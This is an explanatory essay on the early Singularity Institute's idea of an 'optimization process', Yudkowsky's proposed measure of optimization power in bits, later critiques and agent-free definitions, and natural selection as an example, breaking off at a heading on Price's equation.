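# Optimization power in early Singularity Institute writing: a concept for any optimizer, a risk analysis about one AI

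## What the Singularity Institute meant by an optimization process

Writers at the early Singularity Institute used "optimization process" to mean anything that reliably steers toward a small set of outcomes that rank high in some ordering, whether or not it has a mind. Examples include a chess program that keeps reaching won positions and natural selection, which keeps producing animals that survive and breed although nobody plans them. Between about 2002 and 2013, the institute's writers used this idea to think about artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. They also proposed measuring the power of any such process in bits, based on how small a set of outcomes it can reach.

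The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught co-founder, wrote most of the texts that developed the idea of an optimization process. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out a design for a "Friendly" (benevolent) AI and analysed how its psychology would probably differ from a human's.

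Very little of this work appeared in academic journals. The discussion began on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, where Yudkowsky was writing about optimization processes by June 2004. It moved to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. The most important posts date from 2007 and 2008, and in late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used the blog to debate how a breakthrough in AI might unfold. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts moved to LessWrong, a new community site where most later readers found them. Yudkowsky sometimes explained his choice of a word only in the comments on a post.

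### Agents, orderings and threat models

An agent is a single system that models the world, has goals, and chooses actions to reach them, such as a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose her first choice is to get home dry with her hands free, her second is to get home dry with an umbrella, and her last is to get soaked. That ranking is a preference ordering. She can't use it alone to decide what to do when the chance of rain is 30 percent, because it doesn't include how much worse a soaking is. She needs a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. If hers gives 10 to being dry with free hands, 8 to being dry with an umbrella, and 0 to being soaked, then leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. That is less than the certain 8 from taking it, so she should take it. If the 8 were a 5, she should leave it behind, even though her ranking would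 be the same.

The difference matters because an optimization process needs only the ordering. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, introduced a utility function for a separate purpose, to judge how wisely a mind handles uncertain outcomes. An observer can infer the ordering from what the process does, even if it isn't written down inside the process. Economists and decision theorists were already used to this kind of inference. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to SL4, reminded readers that the original mathematics of expected utility starts from a set of consistent decisions and works back to what the decider wants. He added that humans do not run on expected utility.

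There is a danger of seeing optimization everywhere, so Yudkowsky offered a practical test of whether a system is easier to predict by thinking about its goals than by tracking its exact internal state. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. But to predict where the balls on a billiard table will stop, one normally has to follow the collisions.

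The last basic term, "threat model", means an account of who or what could cause harm, and by what steps. Two neighbours in identical houses may agree on every fact about locks and fires, yet the one who worries about burglars buys a window lock, while the one who worries about the wiring buys a smoke alarm. Similarly, a writer can define "optimization process" very broadly and still expect the harm to come from one specific optimization process.

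### Two points, then a third

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he came to the concept. In 2002 he was writing "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter published in 2007, about how natural selection had produced the human mind. He saw natural selection and the human mind as opposites, because evolution is blind and has to play everything out in reality, while a person can look ahead and try things in imagination first. He later compared his younger self to someone who divides fruit into apples and strawberries.

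The contrast had a practical drawback. After the draft went online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked a lot like his picture of human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for human engineers to understand while building it. By 2008 he regarded this as an excuse, and wrote that people who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

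A science-fiction story that he never finished broke the habit. Its plot needed a physical effect that narrowed down what could happen, although the effect neither thought nor evolved. If the effect guaranteed some event C, it also had to guarantee an earlier event B that led to C, and a still earlier event A that led to B. He could then ask what this effect had in common with human intelligence and natural selection. His answer was "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

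He described a device of this kind, the Outcome Pump, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the pump is connected to a coin and the specified outcome is heads, the user will see the coin land heads. The pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. For example, it might reset time with a probability of 99 percent when a fair coin lands heads and 1 percent when it lands tails. Only 1 percent of heads results then survive, compared with 99 percent of tails, so the observed odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails. If the specified outcome is too improbable, the time machine will break down before that outcome occurs.

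In the post's main example, a man in a wheelchair uses the pump to get his mother out of a burning building. The pump does not take instructions in English, so he matches on her photograph and specifies distance from the centre of the building: the farther away she is, the lower the chance of a reset. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. By the ordering he typed in, this is an excellent result. His own ordering was much richer. He would rather have her unhurt than burned, and would prefer a fireman at the door to a purple monster that carries her out and terrifies her, though he would take the monster over the fire. The pump contained none of that, and no understanding that could have supplied it. (In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the post to say that the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". Its point, he wrote, was how much information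 it takes to describe human values.)

The Outcome Pump helped Yudkowsky think about AI without the assumptions that come with the word "goal". People who hear that an AI has goals start to ask whether it will come to see that some goals are better than others, or notice that its programmers meant something else. These questions make no sense when asked about the pump. Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that once he saw a mind as a physical process that narrows the future in the same way, he could finally see what his 1997 AI design would have done. It would have wiped out humanity for no purpose and turned everything in reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

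None of the three cases was a market, company, government or other institution. Yudkowsky might still have counted them, since natural selection is already a distributed optimizer, one whose many parts do not hold the goal or plan of the whole. No antelope, for example, is trying to improve antelopes. The concept was also substrate-neutral, defined by what a process does, whether it is one thing or many. But nothing in his account of the concept's origin required him to think about an optimizer that people had built out of other people. He wrote that account from memory some years afterwards, and warned in the same post that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the year. The safest dating relies on other evidence that he was using the term in print by May 2004, which places the generalization between 2002 and then.

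A few paragraphs after the three points, Yudkowsky's post narrows the idea. It describes "the pulse of the optimization process" as sensory information coming in and motor instructions going out, with a model of the world and a utility function in between. This is an agent, but natural selection has no model of the world, and the Outcome Pump issues no instructions. A commenter called Roko said that his own mind did not work as described, and objected that Yudkowsky had slid from minds in general to utility maximizers. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had collected 71 definitions of intelligence, made the opposite point, that plenty of optimization processes do not deserve the name "mind". Yudkowsky conceded much of this, agreeing that not everything in a mind is optimization and that humans "are hacks", but he answered that "the insight is the insight." Roko seems to have been right about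 the wording. The passage presents one design for an optimizer, the one an AI programmer would think of first, as the optimization process itself.

### The "Really Powerful Optimization Process"

By the spring of 2004, Yudkowsky was using the term polemically. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The paper opens with a "misleading terminology alert", in which he explained that he was still writing "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", but that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Later he warned that such a process "is not a god", and then told readers who wanted to know where it got its power that it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil".

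The alert does not explain why "AI" was misleading, but LessWrong Wiki's later entry *Really powerful optimization process* says that "artificial intelligence" can have anthropomorphic connotations, making people imagine something like a human being. An older wording of the entry, which Davis created as *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, said more bluntly that a nonsentient AI of this kind would be a very powerful device that can change the future in precise ways, not a "successor-species to humanity" or a god to rule over it.

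This mistake came up in the institute's arguments, and *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows how people made it. They kept suggesting an "Oracle", an AI that would answer questions and therefore need no goals. Yudkowsky thought they were relying on their own experience of answering questions. Someone who is asked the time and answers "7:30" does not feel that she wanted anything. Yet her answer depended on a brain that evolution had shaped for such tasks, a watch that engineers had designed, and the money she had bought it with. An Oracle would likewise have to pick good answers out of an enormous number of bad ones, and improve its own code until it could. Readers could quibble about the word "goal", he wrote, but "the optimization pressure has to be there".

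Eight years after the alert, the institute was still trying to avoid the connotations of "intelligence". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) cited psychological studies in which lay people associated intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and dissociated it from dishonesty. An intelligent machine need not fit that description. They therefore replaced "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" throughout their chapter, and recommended the notion of optimization power because it applies to "any agent—human, animal, machine, or otherwise". Yudkowsky's "process" had also included natural selection, which is not an agent in the sense of a single system that models the world and chooses. "Any agent" therefore excludes natural selection, and probably an economy too.

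The new vocabulary discouraged readers from imagining an optimization process as a person, but they could still imagine it as a single thing. Phrases like "a very powerful device" tended to encourage this.

### The nuclear power plant

The best evidence that Yudkowsky meant the concept to apply more widely is his September 2008 reply to a commenter named Will under *Optimization*. Will doubted that it made sense to speak of a really powerful optimization process at all, because how good a car a man can build depends on the society around him. He argued that somebody with the same genes would hit very different targets in the early 1900s and today. With a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, Will wrote, he might put together a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he would manage only a litter or possibly a wooden bicycle.

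Yudkowsky agreed, and answered that he said "optimization processes" instead of just "optimizer" for this reason and also to describe natural selection. He said no single person or crew can produce a nuclear power plant, because "it takes an economy and a history of science". But he added that a good deal of extra effort is concentrated at the end of the problem.

The founder of the approach explains his choice of word by pointing to a whole economy, and to scientists who had mostly died before the power plants were built. This is the clearest early sign that he wanted the concept to cover distributed systems. But the comment is short and can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, the economy is itself an optimization process, with its own ordering that one could infer from its behaviour. On the weaker one, power plants result from the accumulated efforts of many separate optimizers: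 the engineers, firms and physicists. The comment does not make clear which he meant. The weaker reading is enough to answer Will, but only on the stronger one can we ask what an economy is steering towards and whether people would like the result.

Other passages from the same years tend to support the weaker reading, or suggest that Yudkowsky had not considered the matter. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he listed what humanity might choose to write for itself once it had a first approximation of its wishes: a "superintelligence, optimization process, legislative procedure, god, or constitution". A legislative procedure is listed there as an alternative to an optimization process. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) maps all possible minds as a sphere within "a still vaster space" of optimization processes, with the earliest natural selection near the bottom. Yudkowsky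 then wondered whether the space outside the sphere held anything as strong as a human civilization "which we would not recognize as minds". Civilization itself would seem to be a candidate, but he used it only for comparison and gave as his example AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

At least one reader, Samantha Atkins, asked about humanity as a whole. In a question Yudkowsky printed in the 2004 paper, she objected that a Friendly AI would be a solution from outside even if he called it "optimizing processes", and asked why humanity should not improve itself recursively, with each improvement helping with the next. He replied that his plan for one Friendly AI would give people "a breathing space to grow up". If the concept was wide enough for an economy and a history of science, why did the institute's threat model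 cover only a single self-improving machine? What would the institute have said about companies, markets and hospitals if it had applied the concept to them as well?

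## How optimization power is measured

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure an optimizer's strength in *Optimization* and set it out at greater length six weeks later. Without a way to tell strong optimizers from weak ones, a definition broad enough to include an economy is of limited use. The measure requires a list of possible outcomes, a ranking of them, and the actual outcome. The calculation doesn't refer to a mind, so in principle someone could apply it to a company as readily as to a chess program.

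### Bits and playing cards

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives the method. Start by listing every outcome that could have happened, and rank them from worst to best according to what the process is steering toward. Find the outcome that did happen. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high, including that one, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random pick would have turned out at least as well. Finally, take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse its sign:

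optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the result, so 1 bit puts a result in the top half, 2 bits in the top quarter, and 20 bits in roughly the top millionth.

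Suppose a player takes one card from a full deck and wants a high one, with aces at the top. She takes an ace. Four of the 52 cards are at least that good, and 4/52 is 1/13, so she has exerted 3.7 bits. The score changes with the card and also with the ordering:

| Card taken | What the player wants | Cards at least as good | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades | A high card of any suit | 4 of 52 | 3.7 bits |
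| King of spades | A high card of any suit | 8 of 52 | 2.7 bits |
| Ace of spades | That card and no other | 1 of 52 | 5.7 bits |
| Ace of spades | Anything but a spade | 52 of 52 | 0 bits |

The ace of spades appears three times with three different scores, and examining the card wouldn't show which is right. Bits from independent tasks add up. For example, a player who takes an ace from each of two decks has hit a target of 1 in 169, or 7.4 bits.

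Counting cards works because each card is equally likely to turn up. When outcomes aren't equally likely, one instead adds up their baseline probabilities, which are the probabilities they would have without optimization. If half the deck were aces, taking an ace would count as only 1 bit.

Yudkowsky noted that this calculation yields a kind of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. He imagined a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of disorder from something people care about. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. He argued that optimization is possible only because people are indifferent to most of the universe, including that photon.

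Even a random choice scores above zero on average. Among n outcomes ranked without ties, the best scores log₂ n bits and the k-th best scores log₂ (n/k). A random choice is equally likely to land on any of them, so its average score approaches log₂ e, about 1.44 bits, as n grows. For 52 individually ranked cards, the average is 1.36 bits. The average is above zero because some outcomes score above zero and none score below it. It is lower when the ranking is coarser. If the player cares only whether she gets an ace, an ace scores 3.7 bits and any other card scores 0, so random draws average 0.28 bits. A score of one or two bits on a single occasion is therefore no sign of an optimizer. A process that reliably picks the worst card scores 0, which is below the random average.

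### When to call something an optimizer

Yudkowsky's practical test is whether thinking about a system's goals makes it easier to predict. A more exact version, also measured in bits, borrows from the Minimum Message Length principle, a form of Occam's razor. It compares the shortest messages that describe a series of events with and without stating a process's goals and how well it achieves them. Including this information adds length but may shorten the rest of the message. If the whole message is shorter as a result, it is useful to call the process an optimizer.

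Suppose the card player draws a card from a fresh deck 20 times and gets an ace every time. Reporting the 20 aces without mentioning her goal takes 20 × 3.7 = 74 bits. Naming aces as her goal, out of 13 possible ranks, takes 3.7 bits, plus some number of bits to say that she is choosing her cards. Even if that number is 20, the message is about 50 bits shorter. After a single ace there is no saving, because naming the goal takes as many bits as reporting the card. We can reject the claim that some mind wanted a particular random-looking string of 30 coin flips on the same grounds, since specifying the string it wanted takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips.

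Hanson had raised this worry under the first post. He wrote that without a narrow enough idea of what things might want, one could explain any behaviour as optimizing some preferences, though he found it interesting that this caused little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth describing as optimizers keep the same preferences long enough to be observed several times, and that things of the same class, such as two humans, often want similar things.

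A commenter on the October post found a subtler problem, which he compared to a well-known misuse of p-values. The formula gives the chance of doing *at least* this well without an optimizer. To decide whether there is an optimizer, one should compare the chance of this exact result with and without one. If every optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though only one random try in 1,024 would do at least that well. He was right, and the message-length test avoids the problem because it makes this comparison, which the bit count alone does not.

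Even a shorter message isn't enough if a plainer description does equally well. For example, we can predict that a two-headed coin will land heads without saying that it *wants* to. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky revised in May 2026, gives the example of a ball on a complicated mountainside. The best way to predict the ball's path is to follow the slope step by step until the ball gets stuck in a pit. Assuming that the ball is aiming for the bottom leads to the wrong prediction that it will avoid the pits. The chess engine Stockfish, like Deep Blue, is easier to predict from its goal than from a plainer description.

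Yudkowsky acknowledged that the answer therefore depends partly on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think about a human's goals, because it could model the brain like the moving parts of a machine. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their account, when we find that a system has goals, we learn only how well a formal model fits it. That seems correct, but it weakens a risk analysis less than it might appear to, because people who worry about a system want to know whether they themselves can predict it better by asking what it is steering toward.

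The process also needs a consistent ranking of outcomes. In biology, version A of a gene can beat version B, which beats version C, which beats A. A population that goes round this loop keeps changing without getting closer to anything. The formula also breaks down, because which outcomes are "at least as good" is undefined inside the loop. Yudkowsky's rule was that such a process is not optimizing as it cycles, unless the stages are themselves worth having.

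The commenter Lara Foster thought that requiring consistent preferences would disqualify people, because a man who has security gets bored and wants adventure, then tires of adventure and wants security again. Another commenter described a prisoner whose jailer offers him food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner doesn't choose the same thing each time, but his ranking is consistent once the outcomes include how hungry and thirsty he is. The same is probably true of the man who wants adventure if the outcomes include his state. A committee, however, can fail the requirement even though every member meets it. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one.

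### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky did not equate optimization power with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means that the ability must work across different kinds of problems. He didn't want a definition based on playing chess, for example, because in real life someone can win by snatching the opponent's queen off the board, and he thought a good definition should count that as creative. "Efficient" means that the resources used also matter. Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and he thought this treated resources as if they were results. He suggested dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used, which would also rank human engineers above natural selection, because natural selection took billions of years.

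Hanson replied that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. For a chess program, this would show how much results improve with twice the memory and nothing else changed, or with a better method of judging positions on the same hardware, whereas a single ratio combines these effects.

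Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, largely backed away from dividing optimization power by total resources, admitting that this was "handwaving", a way of telling people to consider the resources used. He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. The arithmetic supports him. If each operation were a blind guess, a trillion guesses would reach about 40 bits, and two trillion would reach only about 41. The first mind might therefore only be guessing, while the second has found something that would take about a trillion trillion guesses.

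However, he did not adopt production functions, because a partial derivative still divides an output by an input, only in smaller amounts. A more serious problem was that economists usually count interchangeable units, such as tonnes of steel, and the products of thought are rarely interchangeable. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand separate memories, it is unclear how to count either the output or the inputs. He also did not want to assume in advance how a mind divides up its work or values its resources. Market prices could supply the values, but he pointed out that using them would prevent anyone from asking how smart a whole economy is. This left him with a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

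Hanson also asked how this differed from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. One reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone who buys an iPhone is using the work of the engineers who designed it. Yudkowsky said only that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain, and that he would address the matter in the next day's post. This is a fair answer about intelligence, but Hanson's observation still holds for optimization power. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later accepted it outright and wrote that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He saw no drawback in this, because the point was to measure how powerful a system is in practice. Anyone who uses the measure to look for danger should agree with him, and will then have to consider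 rich and powerful institutions as well as clever machines.

### Easy problems with enormous scores

A commenter called Toby complained that Yudkowsky had not given a single precise example, and supplied two. In the first, a program has to output ten million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits have to form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Millions of times more strings will do, so the program earns fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first problem, and the second is hard. (The logarithm makes this less visible than it should be. A million times as many acceptable strings lowers the score by only 20 bits out of ten million.)

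Yudkowsky replied that Toby found the first problem, producing the string of identical bits, easy because his mind had invented the short program without noticeable effort. A mind that tried strings at random and learned only whether each passed or failed would find it harder than producing the song. He concluded that people have a notion of "impressiveness", which they should build from the simpler notion of optimization and facts about how humans search. Another reader objected that the pass-or-fail tester changes the problem, because the string of identical bits would again be far easier if the tester gave partial credit.

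Yudkowsky's reply is consistent, but if optimization power leaves out how hard a problem is to solve by any method except guessing, it can't be used to distinguish a sophisticated system from a crude one. A later commenter gave the example of two tasks, subtraction and finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, which can be set up to have the same odds of success by luck. Nobody knows a method for the second task that is always fast. A system that could solve every such formula efficiently would be far more powerful than a pocket calculator, but both would get the same score.

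That comment appeared in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012), which asked whether an agreed measure existed. Armstrong doubted that "a million random tries" was a rigorous idea. He also noted that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He wrote that an AI whose plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's, but only slightly better, "is not one to fear". One reader defended the measure by attributing such small gains to the problem being solved. If half of all possible solutions already achieve 99 percent of what is achievable, another 100 bits will hardly help.

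The first person to reply to Armstrong said that Yudkowsky's attempt seemed "of little practical use" and preferred a test by Shane Legg that scores an AI across many environments. He argued that the 2008 measure gives the highest score to exhaustive search, which tries every option, because it doesn't account for time or computing power. Armstrong replied that the measure scores the outcome a system actually achieves, so an AI that will be destroyed within a year scores zero if it spends that year searching. The objection works only against scoring an algorithm apart from its hardware and the time available, and the critic largely conceded this. His complaint about practical use may have been stronger, since Yudkowsky himself had written that nobody can calculate the number for most real problems. Yudkowsky thought of it as a standard to approximate, like ideal probabilistic reasoning.

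### The missing baseline

The baseline is usually the obstacle to an exact calculation, and sometimes it changes the result for trivial reasons. Suppose a program prints a whole number, ranks smaller numbers as better, and prints 0. This counts as about 33 bits of optimization power if the printer has room for ten digits, and about 66 if it has room for twenty. The program does the same thing in both cases, but the second printer allows more numbers that are worse than 0.

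People also change the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky suggested that when humans judge a solution, they count whatever seems obvious to them as likely. An AI that works out something anyone could have told it then appears to have done nothing. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 kept saying that AI had made no progress.

In ordinary cases, it is unclear what "without optimization" means. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through ten junctions, each with three possible turns, and only one route is correct. The friend exerts nearly 16 bits of optimization power if the alternative is turning at random. Abram Demski, another theorist of agency, pointed out in 2023 that this baseline is artificial. The visitor doesn't believe the friend might turn at random, so to construct the baseline he has to disregard the friend's competence as a driver while keeping everything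 else he knows, including the streets and the car. To do that, he must already have decided which part of the situation is the optimizer. If the alternative is instead that the friend stays at home and the visitor calls a taxi, the visitor still reaches the airport, and the friend's score falls almost to zero.

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post, also argued that a measure should account for the surroundings, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. But estimating how likely a taco is by default in each place requires already knowing what makes tasks easy or hard, which is close to what one hoped to measure. The reader called finding the default distribution "the entire problem, basically". Alex Altair, who has worked on the theory of optimization since 2012, defended Yudkowsky by saying that the score is meant to express how surprised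 an observer would be if they believed that no optimizer was present, so it always depends on that observer's beliefs. This explains why the measure needs a baseline, but not which baseline to use.

### Repairs that keep the agent

Most later work has tried to improve the formula while still assuming that something chooses actions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* keeps the 2008 measure for a single outcome and defines the power of an *action* as the average over the outcomes it might lead to. It then tries to include utilities, so that getting the second-best result counts for more if that result is nearly as good as the best. These attempts fail. One bases the score on the share of expected utility above the worst case that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 10, 8 and 0, reaching the best scores 0.85 bits. Adding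 a fourth outcome that has a utility of −1,000 and cannot happen raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits.

The post also examines a proposal by the researcher John Wentworth, who showed that one can convert any utility function into a probability distribution and treat maximizing utility as saving bits. The conversion is sound, but each extra unit of utility then counts as exactly one extra bit. Those units are arbitrary, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing any decision.

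A sequel three months later explained why the search was going badly. It listed six formal requirements, including that rescaling the utilities should make no difference and that an action with higher expected utility should always score higher. It then proved that any measure satisfying all six is expected utility in another form. The 2008 measure fails several of them. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 4, 3 and 0. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives even odds of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but scores higher, at 0.79 bits. Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops one of the six requirements. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would produce an equally good expected result, so wasted effort adds nothing to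 the score.

Altair doubted that the fault needed repair. Like Yudkowsky, he held that optimization requires only an ordering, and he thought that only agents need a utility function. An agent uses one to decide whether a 70 percent chance of a good result beats a 60 percent chance of a better one, a choice that natural selection never makes. If he is right, the 2023 results count against the 2008 formula as a theory of agents but don't undermine it for other optimizers.

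*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns the prediction test into a formula. Given a utility function, it constructs behaviour that is as random as possible while still reaching a certain expected utility. The measure is how much better this behaviour predicts what the system does than random guessing would. Using it requires specifying which variables are the system's decisions, which is easy enough for a mouse in a maze but less obvious for a market.

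Another line of research connects optimization to knowledge. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem limits how far an agent can reduce the disorder of its surroundings without information about them. If the agent does better than the best blind strategy by some number of bits, its actions must carry at least that many bits of information about the initial state of its surroundings. In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, extended this to agents that pursue a specific goal. In the fellow's example, an agent has to go out suitably equipped for the weather. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, it must know something about whether it is raining. The original theorem could not show this, because an agent that always stays at home also produces a perfectly orderly result. Both theorems assume something that takes actions, although it could be as simple as a thermostat.

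### Definitions without an agent

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) drops the agent from the definition. It defines an "optimizing system" as a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points into a small set of target states, and keeps doing so if someone disturbs it along the way. His first example is a program that computes the square root of two by successive estimates. If someone overwrites its current estimate, it still arrives at the same answer. His second is a team of people building a house inside a sealed chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because a nudge changes where they come to rest. Neither is a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

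Flint contrasted this with Yudkowsky's definition, which he described as a question of whether the world has ended up high in an *agent's* preference ordering. This is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky had written "the agent or optimization process's preference ordering". But the definitions do differ, because Yudkowsky's formula measures how improbable the result was, while Flint's definition depends on whether the system would still have got there after a disturbance. Flint's definition therefore excludes some awkward cases, such as a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules in a small region and so looks like optimization if one only counts states. The bottle cap doesn't meet his definition because nothing brings back a molecule that gets outside.

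Flint also dropped the question of which part of a system does the optimizing. Yudkowsky's measure had raised the question of whether a man's liver is an optimizer for his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without it. Flint answered that the optimizing system is the man together with the whole human economy, and that singling out the liver makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. A robot moving a vase divides neatly into an optimizer and the thing it acts on, but a tree is also an optimizing system, since it grows back after someone cuts it down, and it has no such division. He thought that people look for a central mind with intentions because they picture themselves that way. Under his definition, a building crew or a firm counts as an optimizing system without having to be treated as a person.

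Dovetail's wiki page *Optimization* similarly calls any system whose state is moving up a given ordering an optimizing system, and reserves "optimizer" for cases where the effect can be traced to a particular region. It also corrects the old terminology by using bits for an amount of optimization and "power" for bits per unit of time, as in physics. A companion page, *Defining optimization*, says that no formal definition is generally accepted. It accepts the consequence that a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizer, though a boring one, as does Flint. Yudkowsky's 2026 wiki entry leans toward a narrower definition. It ranks Stockfish above the ball and describes an optimization process as "searching for actions and plans", though it still includes natural selection.

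A LessWrong review of Flint's essay described a drawback of defining optimization without an agent. The reviewer argued that an agent can learn, so it can steer toward its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A theory of risk from optimization in general would also have to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, which in Flint's sense optimizes for higher temperatures. These dangers need very different remedies. The objection is strong for bacteria and the climate. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but neither they nor the climate can foresee a countermeasure and plan around it. The objection is much weaker for a company, which can learn and will often hire people to get around obstacles.

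## Natural selection as an optimizer

Natural selection was the Singularity Institute's main example of optimization without a mind. It consists of births and deaths across a whole species, with no plan, foresight or single location. Yet it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, which chance alone would practically never assemble.

In a comment under his post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky guessed that an eye needs at least 100 genes. If half the population had each gene, independently of the others, an animal would inherit all 100 about once in 2^100 births, a result worth 100 bits. Even if 99 percent had each gene, only 37 percent of animals would have the full set. With 1,000 genes, which Yudkowsky thought possible if the count included the visual parts of the brain, only one animal in 23,000 would. Working eyes are common only because nearly all of these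 genes have spread to practically the whole species. Diversity alone would leave the genes scattered among different animals, which answers another commenter's question about why anyone should call evolution an optimizer and not "a simple diversifier" that tries everything possible.

### How a useful gene spreads

The post works through a mutation with a 3 percent advantage, meaning that its carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as other members of the species. Biologists write this advantage as s = 0.03. Two standard formulas give the mutation's prospects in a population of N individuals:

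chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s

The mutation therefore has a 6 percent chance of spreading to every member of the population, which biologists call "fixation". If it does, this takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000, or roughly 19,000 years for humans. Population size matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula, so a population of 500,000 would need 875 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more. With a 1 percent advantage and a population of a million, the time rises to 2,763 generations.

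The chance is low because the mutation starts in one individual, who may by chance pass on no copies. Let p be the probability that the descendants of a single copy never die out. They die out if the line of every copy in the next generation dies out. If the number of copies passed on follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, then 1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p), and for small advantages the solution is close to p = 2s. In the example, the first carrier has a 36 percent chance of passing on no copies. The time follows from compound growth in the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. The ratio grows by about 3 percent a generation, so it takes 384 generations to rise from 1 to 100,000 to even, and another 384 to reach 100,000 to 1.

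A commenter on the post's 2011 rerun gave a more exact formula for the chance of fixation, (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−4Ns)), which yields 5.8 percent in this case. For a mutation that neither helps nor harms its carriers, the formula approaches 1 in 2N, or 1 in 200,000. A 3 percent advantage therefore improves a mutation's chances more than ten-thousandfold, but the mutation still disappears about 94 times in 100.

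These are average figures, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be very surprised to see the process run ten times faster or slower. They assume a constant population and a mutation that takes effect even in animals with a single copy. The advantage also has to be measured in offspring, as one reader pointed out. An animal that runs 1 percent faster than its rivals may win every race and have far more than 1 percent more offspring.

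A lost mutation can occur again, but not soon. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so in a population of a million the same mutation occurs roughly once in 100 generations. Each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of taking hold, so about 1,700 generations pass on average before one does, and it then needs another 920 or so to spread.

Natural selection produces designs with several parts even more slowly, because one gene may be useful only to animals that already have another. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only alongside gene A. When 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. Once everyone has A, that chance is 10 percent. In practice A must become common before B can spread much, and B must become common before a third gene that depends on both can.

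### Price's equation

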